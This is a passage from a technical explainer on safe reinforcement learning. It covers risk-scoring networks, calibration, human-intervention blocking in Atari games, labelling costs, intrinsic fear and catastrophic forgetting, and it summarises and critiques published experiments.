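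Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, compared a small convolutional network that used one image with a recurrent network, which carries information forward through a sequence of images. Both predicted whether a simulated racing car would be off the track a given number of frames later. At 60 frames, both had a miss rate of about 27 per cent. At 180 frames, the rate was 54 per cent with a single image and 45 per cent with a sequence. On a small physical car, predicting 90 frames ahead, using a sequence reduced the miss rate from 43 to 39 per cent but also lowered the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, from 77 to 70. The benefit of earlier images thus depended on the task and on how far ahead the network predicted, and fewer misses could come with more false alarms.

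Earlier frames also help a network predict the risk from obstacles the camera no longer shows, so *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) gives its collision model a history of images. *PREFAIL* (2026), which predicts failures when a robot lifts and places objects, combines a convolutional layer with the motion between consecutive images and the network's own earlier risk scores.

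### Learning from rare danger

During training, a loss function measures how far each score p is from its label y, which is 1 for a dangerous action and 0 for a safe one. The usual choice for yes-or-no labels is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

For a dangerous action, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.1 gives 2.3, and a score of 0.01 gives 4.6. Confident mistakes are therefore the most expensive. (Thananjeyan and colleagues used squared error instead, since their critic learns from a score for the next state.)

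In the Pong data, 120 observations were catastrophes, or one in 166. A network that ignored the image and gave every action a score of 1/166 would have an average loss of 0.037, compared with 0.69 if it gave every action a score of 0.5. Training finds this solution quickly because it only has to lower the final bias. With a threshold of 0.5, the network would be 99.4 per cent accurate but miss every catastrophe. To do better, it has to learn from the few catastrophes in the data. Saunders and colleagues trained on 400 examples at a time, so a random batch would contain 2.4 catastrophes on average, and about one batch in eleven would have none.

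With enough data, the cross-entropy loss still leads to the right probabilities. Even if all its scores are low, a network can be useful as long as dangerous actions score higher than safe ones and the threshold is low enough to separate them. Saunders and colleagues list no correction for the imbalance in Pong, but for the two harder games they weighted the examples so that the dangerous and safe classes counted equally. At Pong's ratio, this weighting would make each catastrophe count as much as 165 safe observations.

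Drawing half of each batch from the dangerous examples, as Lipton and colleagues did, has the same effect on average as weighting. With weights, a batch that contains five catastrophes changes the network far more than a batch with none, which can make training unstable. Half-and-half batches are steadier, but the network would train on each of the 120 Pong catastrophes 165 times for every pass through the safe observations, and might memorise those images. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, makes memorisation less likely, and Saunders and colleagues used it in the harder games.

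Both methods are still in use. *PREFAIL* mixes high-risk and low-risk examples evenly, Mao and colleagues resample their data to equal numbers, and Liu and colleagues weight the two classes.

### Turning a balanced score back into a probability

A score of 0.9 after balanced training can mean a much smaller true risk, and the reason is easier to see using odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1.

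Suppose some combination of image and action is nine times as common among the dangerous examples as among the safe ones. In balanced batches, the odds that it is dangerous are 9 to 1, and a well-trained network outputs 0.9. But if only 1 per cent of the original examples were dangerous, there was one dangerous example for every 99 safe ones. The true odds are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 8 per cent. In general,

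true odds = output odds × base-rate odds

where the base rate is the share of dangerous examples before balancing. The table applies the formula to three scores:

| Network output | True risk at a base rate of 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |

Designers can build the correction into the network by adding the logarithm of the base-rate odds to the logit. For a base rate of 1 per cent, this means subtracting 4.6. Without the correction, they would need a threshold of about 0.92 to stop actions with a true risk above 10 per cent.

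The correction assumes that balancing changed only the proportions of dangerous and safe examples. It fails if designers also staged unusual accidents, since those would differ from the ones the agent encounters on its own. A lower accident rate later in training doesn't necessarily mean the base rate should change. The agent may be avoiding dangerous places where actions are still as risky as before.

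### Checking and repairing calibration

The base-rate correction deals with one known distortion. To find others, designers check the scores on data the network did not train on. They sort the predictions into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its cases that were dangerous. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

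Suppose 900 actions have an average score of 0.02, and 9 of them are dangerous. Another 100 have an average score of 0.6, and 20 of them are dangerous. The gaps between the average score and the fraction of dangerous actions are 0.01 and 0.4, so the calibration error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049. This looks small even though the network overstates the risk threefold in the second group, where a gate would act.

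A network that gives every action the base rate of danger as its risk score has a calibration error of zero, so calibration error can't show whether a network distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between each risk score and its label, partly reflects this ability. But when danger is rare, almost any network that gives low risk scores has a low Brier score, so the result needs to be compared with the Brier score of a constant risk score.

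The usual repair leaves the network alone and adjusts its outputs. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, which makes overconfident scores less extreme. Isotonic regression fits a rising staircase from scores to observed frequencies, so it can correct different parts of the range by different amounts. Mao and colleagues tried seven such methods on data they had set aside. For their single-image network, the calibration error fell from 0.139 to 0.009 on the simulated racing car at 180 frames, and from 0.280 to 0.075 on the physical car at 90 frames. Some of the original error probably came from their balanced training. (Their figures for a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, do not fit together. A calibration error of 0.74 implies a Brier score of at least 0.55, but they report 0.19.)

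These repairs don't improve the order of the scores. If the network scores a dangerous action below a safe one, a step function that never decreases can at best make the scores equal. The calibrated scores are also still uncertain. Mao and colleagues calculated error bounds for groups of them, and for the racing car the bounds averaged 0.09. A bound of that size is useful for a score near 0.5, but it is more than four times as large as a score of 0.02.

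### Pretrained encoders and world models

The encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into features. Researchers now often take an encoder already trained on millions of images and train only a small network on top of it to score the risk. Liu and colleagues use DINOv2, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. Deng and colleagues use the encoder of a world model. Both teams freeze the encoder, so risk training does not change its weights. Another option is to fine-tune the encoder, so that training on the danger labels changes its weights too.

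*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* compared these options. Its safety filters estimate how close the agent will come to failure even if it responds as well as possible, and switch to a safe policy when that margin is too small. The table shows the average number of steps per episode that the agent spent in a failure state, such as a collision, in three simulated tasks. ResNet-50 and R3M are large convolutional networks, the first trained on labelled photographs and the second on first-person video.

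| Encoder | Humanoid robot's hand | Simple car | Car among hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.06 |
| ResNet-50, frozen | 5.40 | 8.76 | 54.82 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 5.30 | 5.50 | 19.74 |
| R3M, fine-tuned | 0.44 | 7.90 | 48.52 |
| DINOv2 summary vector, frozen | 1.28 | 4.96 | 48.62 |
| DINOv2 summary vector, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.60 | 30.68 |
| World-model encoder, frozen | 3.82 | 4.66 | 48.26 |
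| Vision transformer trained from scratch | 2.82 | 5.96 | 36.04 |

Fine-tuning usually helped, and the fine-tuned DINOv2 summary vector gave the most consistent results. But when the car drove among hazards, ResNet-50, a fine-tuned convolutional network, did better than DINOv2 and almost as well as the best encoder, the fine-tuned vision transformer VC-1 (19.40 steps). R3M, also convolutional, nearly matched DINOv2 with the humanoid, so these results do not show that transformers are better in general. The car was also safer partly because it did less. It reached its goal in every episode without a filter, but in only 26 per cent of episodes with fine-tuned DINOv2 and 20 per cent with fine-tuned ResNet-50. Each result comes from 50 test episodes, and the network trained from scratch was a transformer, so the comparison gives little evidence about a small convolutional network like the one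 for Pong.

Mao and colleagues also report results for a small convolutional network. Their strongest world model for the racing car compressed each image into codes and predicted the codes for later frames. At 180 frames, it missed 36 per cent of unsafe cases, while the small network missed 54 per cent. On the physical car at 90 frames, the two had the same F1 score and nearly the same miss rate. On the pole-balancing task at 30 frames, the small network had the higher F1 score, 95 to 88.

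A larger encoder is not necessarily safer. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced CLIP with a vision-language model about 80 times its size, safety did not improve. Larger encoders also take more memory. The pretrained safety filters, including their world models, took up 275 to 611 megabytes, while the Pong network's weights would fit in 78 kilobytes. The filters needed less than 20 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for the lakeside car's ten decisions a second.

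Pretrained features can also lose the exact position of a hazard, whereas the Pong network preserved it by skipping pooling. Deng and colleagues tested their system in mazes that were new to it. When they scored risk from a single summary of the whole image, the agent reached its goal safely in 53 per cent of tasks. They then added a network that mapped risk across the image, and read the map around each position the agent was predicted to reach. Safe arrivals rose to 78 per cent, and the share of dangerous cases that the estimator caught rose from 60 to 96 per cent.

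## Can a network trained on human interventions stop every catastrophic action?

The small Pong network was part of a larger experiment in which Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a task from scratch without causing a catastrophe. A person guarded the agent at first, and a network did so afterwards. This scheme, called human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders but not in Road Runner. The researchers concluded that the labelling would take far too long in harder environments.

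### From a human guard to a network

Saunders and colleagues let the person watching decide which actions were catastrophic and which were merely bad, instead of writing a formal definition of danger. For example, a car that is learning to drive is allowed to go too slowly but must never hit a pedestrian.

An untrained agent began playing the game, which was slowed down so that a person could keep up. The person saw each frame and the action the agent proposed. If the action looked catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its reward. The software recorded the frame, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. Saunders and Sastry were the supervisors, and this phase lasted about 4.5 hours.

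They then paused the game and trained a convolutional network to predict which actions the person would have blocked. To block actions that scored above a threshold, they could start with a very low one, which stops many harmless actions, and raise it until the agent had enough freedom to learn the game. They accepted false alarms because missing a single catastrophic action would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

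Finally, the network replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The network checked the agent's actions the whole time. This was necessary in Pong, where the agent still proposed a forbidden move about once in 100,000 frames after it had learned to play well.

The network only had to recognise dangerous actions. Simple rules chose the replacements:

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result with the network in charge |
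|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | The agent's next choice | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

In Road Runner, the agent received a penalty for each blocked choice and had to choose again. The gate never blocked the action with the lowest risk score, so the agent always had at least one move. If every action was dangerous, the gate would still allow the one with the lowest score.

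### Only accidents avoidable at the last moment

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid by changing just its last action. The person only had to see that a catastrophe was about to happen and know a move that would prevent it, which takes no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames before the ball gets past the paddle. The person would have had to block a move that looked harmless at the time.

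On the lakeside road, a person can stop a slow car from turning into the water, but can't stop one that is already going too fast and is too close to the water to brake in time. The person also needs time to react, which researchers can provide by slowing down a video game, but they can't slow down real traffic.

### What the network prevented

Without a guard, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The death rate in Road Runner was 0.005 per frame, or one death every 200 frames. The network reduced this fifty-fold, to one every 10,000 frames. That is a large improvement, but it still means about 1,000 deaths in ten million frames. (An earlier Road Runner network failed late in training, and these results come from its replacement, which they trained after correcting mistakes in the labels.)

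Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that constant blocking made the games harder to learn, even though it meant the agent's moves did not always have their usual effect. The guarded agents improved faster and scored higher than agents that were penalized but free to cause catastrophes.

The Pong network also protected agents it had not been trained on. Its training data came from A3C, a close relative of the A2C agent in the island experiment. Saunders and colleagues then used it with A3C agents of different designs, a deep Q-network, and an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and all of these agents still mastered the game. One period of human labelling could therefore serve many later experiments. But Pong is an easy case, because a paddle near the bottom of the screen looks the same whichever agent is moving it, and there is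 only one way to enter the zone, even for an agent trained to do so.

### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

C is the total time, t is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ (rho) is the number of observations for every catastrophe among them, and N is the number of catastrophes the network needs to learn from. For Pong,

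C = 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds

or about 4.4 hours.

The labelling was this quick because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If Saunders and colleagues had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous labelling. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which they treat as the limit for a person, it would have taken 14 days. Dangerous examples take longer to collect from a safer agent, which is a problem for people working with physical machines, who would want to start with a careful one.

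A more reliable network would also need more examples, at least for testing. If a network catches all of 120 unseen catastrophes, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that its miss rate is below about 2.5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 catastrophes, with none missed. At the Pong rates, collecting them would take 111 hours with the untrained agent and more than seven years with the careful one.

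Blocking can make examples of catastrophic actions rarer. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. When the person stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples for all three barriers would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. In other games, the danger is hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall off ledges in many rooms. An agent might need 100 million frames to find them all, and a person would need at least a year to watch it.

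One of their proposals was to call the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar place. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives similar advice for robots, and describes human attention as most informative before an irreversible contact, in states the policy has not trained on, and when signals about the outcome disagree. Calling the person less often could save a great deal of time. But the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is nearly as hard as the original problem.

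### Adding a model of the environment

Another way to save labour is to use an agent that learns from fewer steps. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, added a dynamics model, which is a world model that also predicts the reward. Their agent used it to simulate random sequences of actions, then took the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. Successful runs then provided initial training for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. A person blocked dangerous moves for at most 1,000 steps before a network took over.

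They tested the system on a four-by-four grid with fire squares and on Leike and colleagues' island, which the agent saw as small images. These are the total catastrophes during training:

| Agent | Grid with fire | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary agent with blocking network | 54 | 157 |
| Agent with dynamics model | 49 | 100 |
| Agent with dynamics model and blocking network | 7 | 22 |

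The combination worked best in both environments, though it didn't prevent every catastrophe. On the island, the blocking network reduced the ordinary agent's catastrophes by only a sixth, even though after 1,000 labelled steps the networks caught at least 96 per cent of the dangerous moves in the test data. This may be because an agent that is stopped from entering the water stays in the game and can try again.

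Prakash and colleagues also found that a blocking network raised fewer false alarms when it was trained on data from the agent with the dynamics model. With 1,000 labelled steps, 81 per cent of the moves it flagged were dangerous, compared with 70 per cent for a network trained on the ordinary agent's data. They report that it also caught more of the dangerous moves on average, but in their own figures it caught 98 per cent across four amounts of training data, and the other network caught 98.5 per cent.

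*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses accidents that an agent can't avoid at the last moment, which Saunders and colleagues had left out. The system simulates several steps ahead, and a group of networks trained on human labels scores each predicted step. If the highest score exceeds the threshold, a planner chooses a different action.

A test by Xu and colleagues shows why looking ahead matters. A puck with a top speed of 0.025 units per step has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the easy version it can stop in one step, but in the hard version it can slow by only 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from top speed. Xu and colleagues compared their system with a version of HIRL that had the same blocking networks and planner but did not look ahead. HIRL coped with the easy puck but failed with the hard one and in three tasks with a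 robot arm and a four-legged robot. The full system had almost no catastrophes with either puck and avoided them effectively in the other tasks. The two systems also differed in how they penalised danger and explored, so looking ahead may not explain the whole difference. Looking ahead also works only if the simulation covers enough steps, and Xu and colleagues had to set that number by hand.

Labelling took about three hours for the puck and the arm and five for the four-legged robot, at roughly 0.1 seconds per label. By the formula, that is about 108,000 and 180,000 labels. Xu and colleagues kept ρ low by hiding the penalty for collisions, so that the agent didn't learn to avoid the obstacle, and by sometimes starting the agent near it. The person only had to mark contact with the obstacle, not predict it. This is easy in a simulator. But if a puck needs 13 steps to stop, a person who reacts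 at the moment of contact is too late to save it, so on a physical machine some of these labels would come from real collisions.

### Labels from recordings and vision-language models

A person can label recordings much faster than live play. For *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), the lead author labelled 1,300 recorded robot runs in about two and a half hours by marking the frame where each failure began. Earlier frames counted as safe and later ones as failures. This took about seven seconds per run, regardless of its length. The shortcut works only if failures last until the end of the recording. It also requires the robot to fail first, which a person supervising live play is meant to prevent.

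The paper suggested that vision-language models could do the marking instead. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested eleven of them on 500 images of a simulated robot arm. Half of the images showed a failure, in which the arm had disturbed an object it was supposed to leave alone. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4 per cent of the failures and 95.2 per cent of the safe images. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6 per cent of the failures but also flagged 64.4 per cent of the safe images as failures. Several others classified almost every image as safe.

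When danger is rare, error rates like these make most danger labels wrong. At the same error rates on the Pong data, the most accurate model would have found about 68 of the 120 catastrophes and wrongly flagged about 950 of the 19,800 safe observations, so only 7 per cent of its danger labels would have been right. Tabbara and colleagues concluded that such models might help to train a risk estimator but were not reliable enough to define danger for a safety filter. Newer models may do better. The test was also hard in one respect, because a single image does not always show whether an object has moved from where it started.

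Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-SAFE*, used a vision-language model to label driving recorded in a simulator. The model gave each camera image a safety score, with the car's speed as an additional input. The prompt set reference points, such as 1.0 for an empty highway, 0.5 for a pedestrian near the kerb, 0.3 for a red light and at most 0.1 for an imminent crash. They then trained a predictor to imitate the scores, so the agent never had to wait for the large model. On this scale, a car waiting properly at a red light might score only 0.3, so a low score does not always mean that an accident is likely. Qu and colleagues also capped the score wherever the simulator's own risk measure was high, so the labels did not come from the model alone.

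Their agent learned less from rewards in low-scoring states, but it did not use the scores to block actions. A separate cost limit discouraged dangerous behavior. The system had the highest driving score in five of six kinds of task, but the lowest safety cost in only three.

Better results also don't prove that a model recognises danger. Tetteh and Fleming's system computed a changing confidence value from CLIP's scores. When they replaced this value with a constant, they detected no difference in the catastrophe rate.

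### Robots that need less human help

Recent work on physical robots automates more of the person's job, including choosing what the robot should do instead. In HIL-SERL, a widely used method, an operator watches a robot learn and takes control when it goes wrong. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect when a robot was making no progress and return it to a more promising position. They reported 57 per cent fewer human interventions than with earlier methods, and an 8.6 per cent higher success rate.

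That model learned when to intervene before the robot started training, so it could not adjust as the robot improved. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained the two together. At each decision point, a small Q-network leaves the robot's policy in control, steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or runs a programmed sequence of movements. Help carries a small cost, so the Q-network learns to use it only when it is worth having. They compared four methods on five tasks with a robot arm, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel:

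| Method | Average success rate | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

In this comparison, UniIntervene again needed far less human help than HIL-SERL, but it was no more successful.

The drop to 0.77 per cent shows how much labour the new system saves, but neither column includes accidents. People mostly help when the robot is stuck or off course, and someone still stands by to stop it in an emergency. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends recording these roles separately, because otherwise one intervention can count as a safety measure, as training data and as evidence of the robot's independence.

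Lin and colleagues also withdraw help as the robot improves, whereas the Pong network stayed active permanently. At regular intervals, their system lets the robot work unaided for a short time. It lengthens these periods after several successes in a row and shortens them if the arm strays too far or someone has to step in. This is reasonable when failure means a badly folded towel, but not for the lakeside car, which could end up in the water the first time it failed unaided.

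## What happens when the score lowers the reward instead of blocking the action?

A reward penalty protects the lakeside car only if the car learns to avoid the lake and retains what it has learned. Once the car stays out of the lake, it stops adding accidents to its training data, and its network can gradually return to choosing actions that cause them.

### How an agent forgets an accident

A deep Q-network usually trains on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. Suppose the car drives into the lake 1,000 times in its first 100,000 steps and then learns to avoid it. If the buffer holds the latest million steps, the last accident drops out at about step 1.1 million. Keeping every step only delays the problem, because accidents become a smaller and smaller share of the buffer. After ten million steps, only one stored step in 10,000 is an accident, and about one in 300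 batches of 32 steps includes an accident.

A neural network uses the same weights for every image, so each update that improves its estimates for the middle of the road also slightly shifts its estimates for the water's edge. With no new accidents to correct the error, steering left may eventually look like the best action again. A table of Q-values would keep its estimates for the water's edge while the agent stayed away from it, because the agent updates only the entries for states it visits.

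Researchers call this loss of knowledge catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as a significant barrier to learning tasks one after another. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the first version of their work on intrinsic fear, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues pointed out that a self-driving car with this flaw would have to hit a few pedestrians every so often to retain what it had learned about avoiding them.

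### Four rates from Pong

Saunders and colleagues compared their blocking network with a reward penalty. In the penalty version, a person blocked the agent's catastrophic actions at first, but later the agent only lost reward for each catastrophe. The penalty was 46 points larger than the best return the agents achieved in Pong and 15,000 points larger in Road Runner, so no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the algorithm clipped every reward to 1 or −1, which ruled out a penalty of that size. The penalized agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not seem to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

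There were two obvious suspects. The Pong agent drew its moves from a probability distribution, so it could pick a forbidden move by bad luck. It also kept learning, so it could forget. Saunders and colleagues took the agent that still had its blocking network and counted the catastrophes it attempted per episode, with each factor switched on or off:

| How the agent chose its moves | Still learning | Learning switched off |
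|---|---|---|
| Random draw from its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random choices while the agent was still learning increased the rate of forbidden attempts from about one in 83 episodes to about one in 13. Once the network ranks a forbidden move first, an agent that always takes its first choice will keep repeating it, which may explain the increase. The attempts stopped completely only when the agent neither learned nor chose at random.

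Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability that the learning agent assigned to a catastrophic move. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, this probability still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. They concluded that forgetting caused the variation. The table is clear evidence that continued learning played a role, although some other instability in training could produce a similar pattern.

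Switching learning off is a limited remedy because it freezes the network in its current state, in which the probability could be 0.3. The car also cannot adapt when the road ices over.

### Intrinsic fear, step by step

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is to train a second network on accidents alongside the Q-network. This network, which they call a danger model, estimates the risk of states rather than actions. It has the same architecture as the Q-network except for the output layer, so an agent with a convolutional Q-network would also have a convolutional danger model.

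1. **Act and store.** The agent chooses an action by the epsilon-greedy rule and stores the step in its replay buffer.
2. **Label in hindsight.** After a catastrophe, the agent applies the hindsight labels described earlier and sorts the episode's states into a danger list and a safe list. Lipton and colleagues call the cut-off, k steps before the catastrophe, the fear radius. If the episode lasted fewer than k steps, all its states go on the danger list.
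3. **Train the danger model.** After every step, the danger model trains on one batch, half from each list.
4. **Train the Q-network.** The Q-network also trains on one batch, with a penalty for danger in its target.

Step 3 guards against forgetting because half of every batch still comes from the moments leading up to an accident, even if the last accident happened a million steps ago.

In the notation used earlier, the target in step 4 is

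target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

where F(s′) is the danger model's score for the next state and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. (The paper leaves γ out of this formula but includes it in its description of ordinary Q-learning.) If the step ends in a catastrophe, there is no next action to consider and the target is r − λ.

Suppose the car can accelerate into a bend, earning 1 point and reaching a state worth 50, or brake, earning 0.5 points and reaching a state worth 48. With γ = 0.95, the ordinary targets are 48.5 and 46.1, so the car learns to accelerate. Now suppose the next state has a danger score of 0.35 after accelerating and 0.05 after braking. Subtracting λ = 10 times the danger score lowers the targets to 45.0 and 45.6, so the car learns to brake. By lowering the value at the bend, the penalty also lowers the value of the states that lead to it.

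Lowering the reward corrects a forgetful agent earlier. If its policy drifts towards the water, its training targets fall before it reaches the edge, and it can learn to turn back without another accident. But like any penalty, the lower reward doesn't immediately stop a dangerous action.

The fear factor starts at zero and rises in a straight line to its full value:

λ at step t = the smaller of λ and λ × t ÷ (length of the phase-in)

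Lipton and colleagues phased in the penalty gradually because an untrained agent fails quickly. In one of their tasks, early episodes lasted fewer than 20 steps, so with a fear radius of 20, every state was added to the danger list. A full penalty at that stage would punish the agent in every state it visited.

Changing the reward may change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues argue that it should not if the best policy never comes near a catastrophe and the danger model is accurate, because only policies that enter danger zones then lose reward. Their own example of a robot barber is a hard case for this argument, because the closest shave comes very near to a cut. Their 2018 revision added theorems on how much the penalty and the danger model's mistakes can reduce return.

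### A hill, a pole and a submarine

Lipton and colleagues designed their first test, Adventure Seeker, to provoke forgetting. A player stands on a hill that runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and each move takes the player about 0.01 up or down, with random noise. The reward at each step equals the player's position, but a player who goes past the top falls off. A simple solution is for the player to climb when below a certain height and descend when above it.

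An ordinary deep Q-network quickly found a nearly optimal policy. As training continued, it kept switching between that policy and one that always moved right, off the edge. Over five runs, the rate of falls levelled off.

With a fear radius of five moves, λ = 40 and a phase-in of 1,000 moves, every agent trained with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 attempts. Five moves cover only about a twentieth of the hill, but that is enough room to turn round in this game.

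Two simpler remedies failed. The agent still fell when trained with expected Sarsa, a variant of the update rule that had kept Leike and colleagues' agent away from the whisky. Replaying past failures more often when training the Q-network brought no improvement over the ordinary version, which suggests that keeping old accidents in the training data may not be enough.

In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and fails if the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. An ordinary deep Q-network typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short fear radius. Some agents ran for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, while others did badly. The unsuccessful agents' danger models gave scores above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a failure, when it was already too late to save the pole. The successful agents'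 models often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, so they detected danger while it was still mild.

They therefore raised the radius to 20 and phased the penalty in over a million steps. A state that comes 15 steps before one failure may come 50 steps before another, so similar states are labelled both dangerous and safe, and the model learns an intermediate score. These ambiguous labels, usually a nuisance in training a classifier, helped here by making the penalty rise gradually instead of suddenly. Over five runs, the agents with intrinsic fear far outperformed those without it.

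The third test was Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers under water, shoots fish for points and must surface for oxygen. Losing any of the three lives counted as a catastrophe. With a fear radius of 5 and λ = 0.5, intrinsic fear gave a significantly higher total reward but a similar catastrophe rate, averaged over three runs. The agents had fewer catastrophes early on, then began to accept more of them in exchange for more points.

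An agent that is only penalized for danger will still take a dangerous action if the reward it gains exceeds the penalty. Seaquest also fits the method's main assumption poorly, since a player who kept well away from the fish might score very little. The method succeeded there when measured by reward, but it barely reduced the number of deaths. The 2018 revision extended the experiments to two more Atari games, Asteroids and Freeway.

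### A memory of unsafe states

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, kept the idea of learned fear but replaced the danger model with a list of remembered unsafe states. They were trying to correct a different error, which is that agents that learn to keep their expected cost below a limit tend to underestimate that cost. These agents look for the action with the lowest estimate, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. If two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12, the lower estimate will be 9 on average.

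Their method, MICE, compares the current state with the ten most similar states in memory and adds an extra cost:

extra cost = √[sum of 0.001 ÷ (d² + 0.001)]

where d is the distance to each remembered state. If all ten are identical to the current state, the extra cost is √10, or 3.16 before rescaling. At a distance of 0.1 from all ten, it falls to 0.95. The method reduces the extra cost when the agent's estimates turn out too high.

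Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks in simulation, with six runs of ten million steps each. MICE exceeded the cost limit much less than the comparison methods and earned similar rewards. When they replaced its memory-based cost with a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15, rewards fell, and a cost of 5 led to more violations than a cost of 3. A penalty's effectiveness therefore depends on where it applies as well as on its size.

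The memory holds unsafe states from the previous version of the policy, to match the agent's current behavior. This may bring back the problem that intrinsic fear was meant to solve, because a policy that has become safe reaches few new unsafe states to store. Gao and colleagues limit how far the policy can change in one update, which should slow any drift. The method also relies on distances between states, which would be a weak guide to danger if the states were raw camera images.

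### Fear from 38 examples

With intrinsic fear, the agent must have accidents before it can learn to avoid them. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, instead gave the agent a few demonstrations of danger. They tested it in Sidewalk, a simulated street where the agent sees through a camera and has to reach a goal without stepping into the road. Stepping into the road ends the episode but carries no penalty, so the reward doesn't indicate that it was a mistake.

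The demonstrations were short image sequences. In 38 of them an agent approached the danger within three actions, and in another 38 it moved in other directions. A network with an external memory learned to tell the two kinds apart. While the main agent trained, the network compared the agent's last few images with those stored in memory and estimated the probability that the agent was heading for danger. If the probability exceeded a threshold, the agent lost reward in proportion.

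Sanchez and colleagues tried three thresholds, along with an agent without fear and one that judged danger from a single image. Each result is an average over five runs of 1,000 episodes, and an episode could last at most 150 steps:

| Method | Episode length | Fear penalty per episode | Reward from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 ± 7.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear from a single image | 60.8 ± 18.5 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
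| Low threshold (0.25) | 128.7 ± 9.1 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135.4 ± 10.9 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108.0 ± 6.5 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

At the low and middle thresholds, episodes lasted longer than they did without fear, which suggests that the agents stayed out of the road for longer. But they almost never reached the goal, whereas methods that start from a known good policy earn about 0.77 on the same task.

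The results don't fully fit Sanchez and colleagues' explanation. They expected a low threshold to produce the most cautious agent and the longest episodes, since it penalizes anything that loosely resembles danger. But the middle threshold gave the longest episodes, although that difference in length may be due to chance because the episode lengths for the low and middle thresholds overlap. They also expected agents with higher thresholds to find the goal more often, but the best reward fell from 0.057 at the low threshold to 0.026 at the middle one, then rose to 0.082 at the high one.

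The single-image version had a more serious problem. It penalised the agent at every step, by about half a point on average, so the agent kept losing reward for as long as it stayed alive. It lost the least by walking into the road to end the episode quickly, and episodes became much shorter. A risk score used as a penalty has to be close to zero in safe places, or the agent may learn to seek out accidents.

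### Penalise, block or do both

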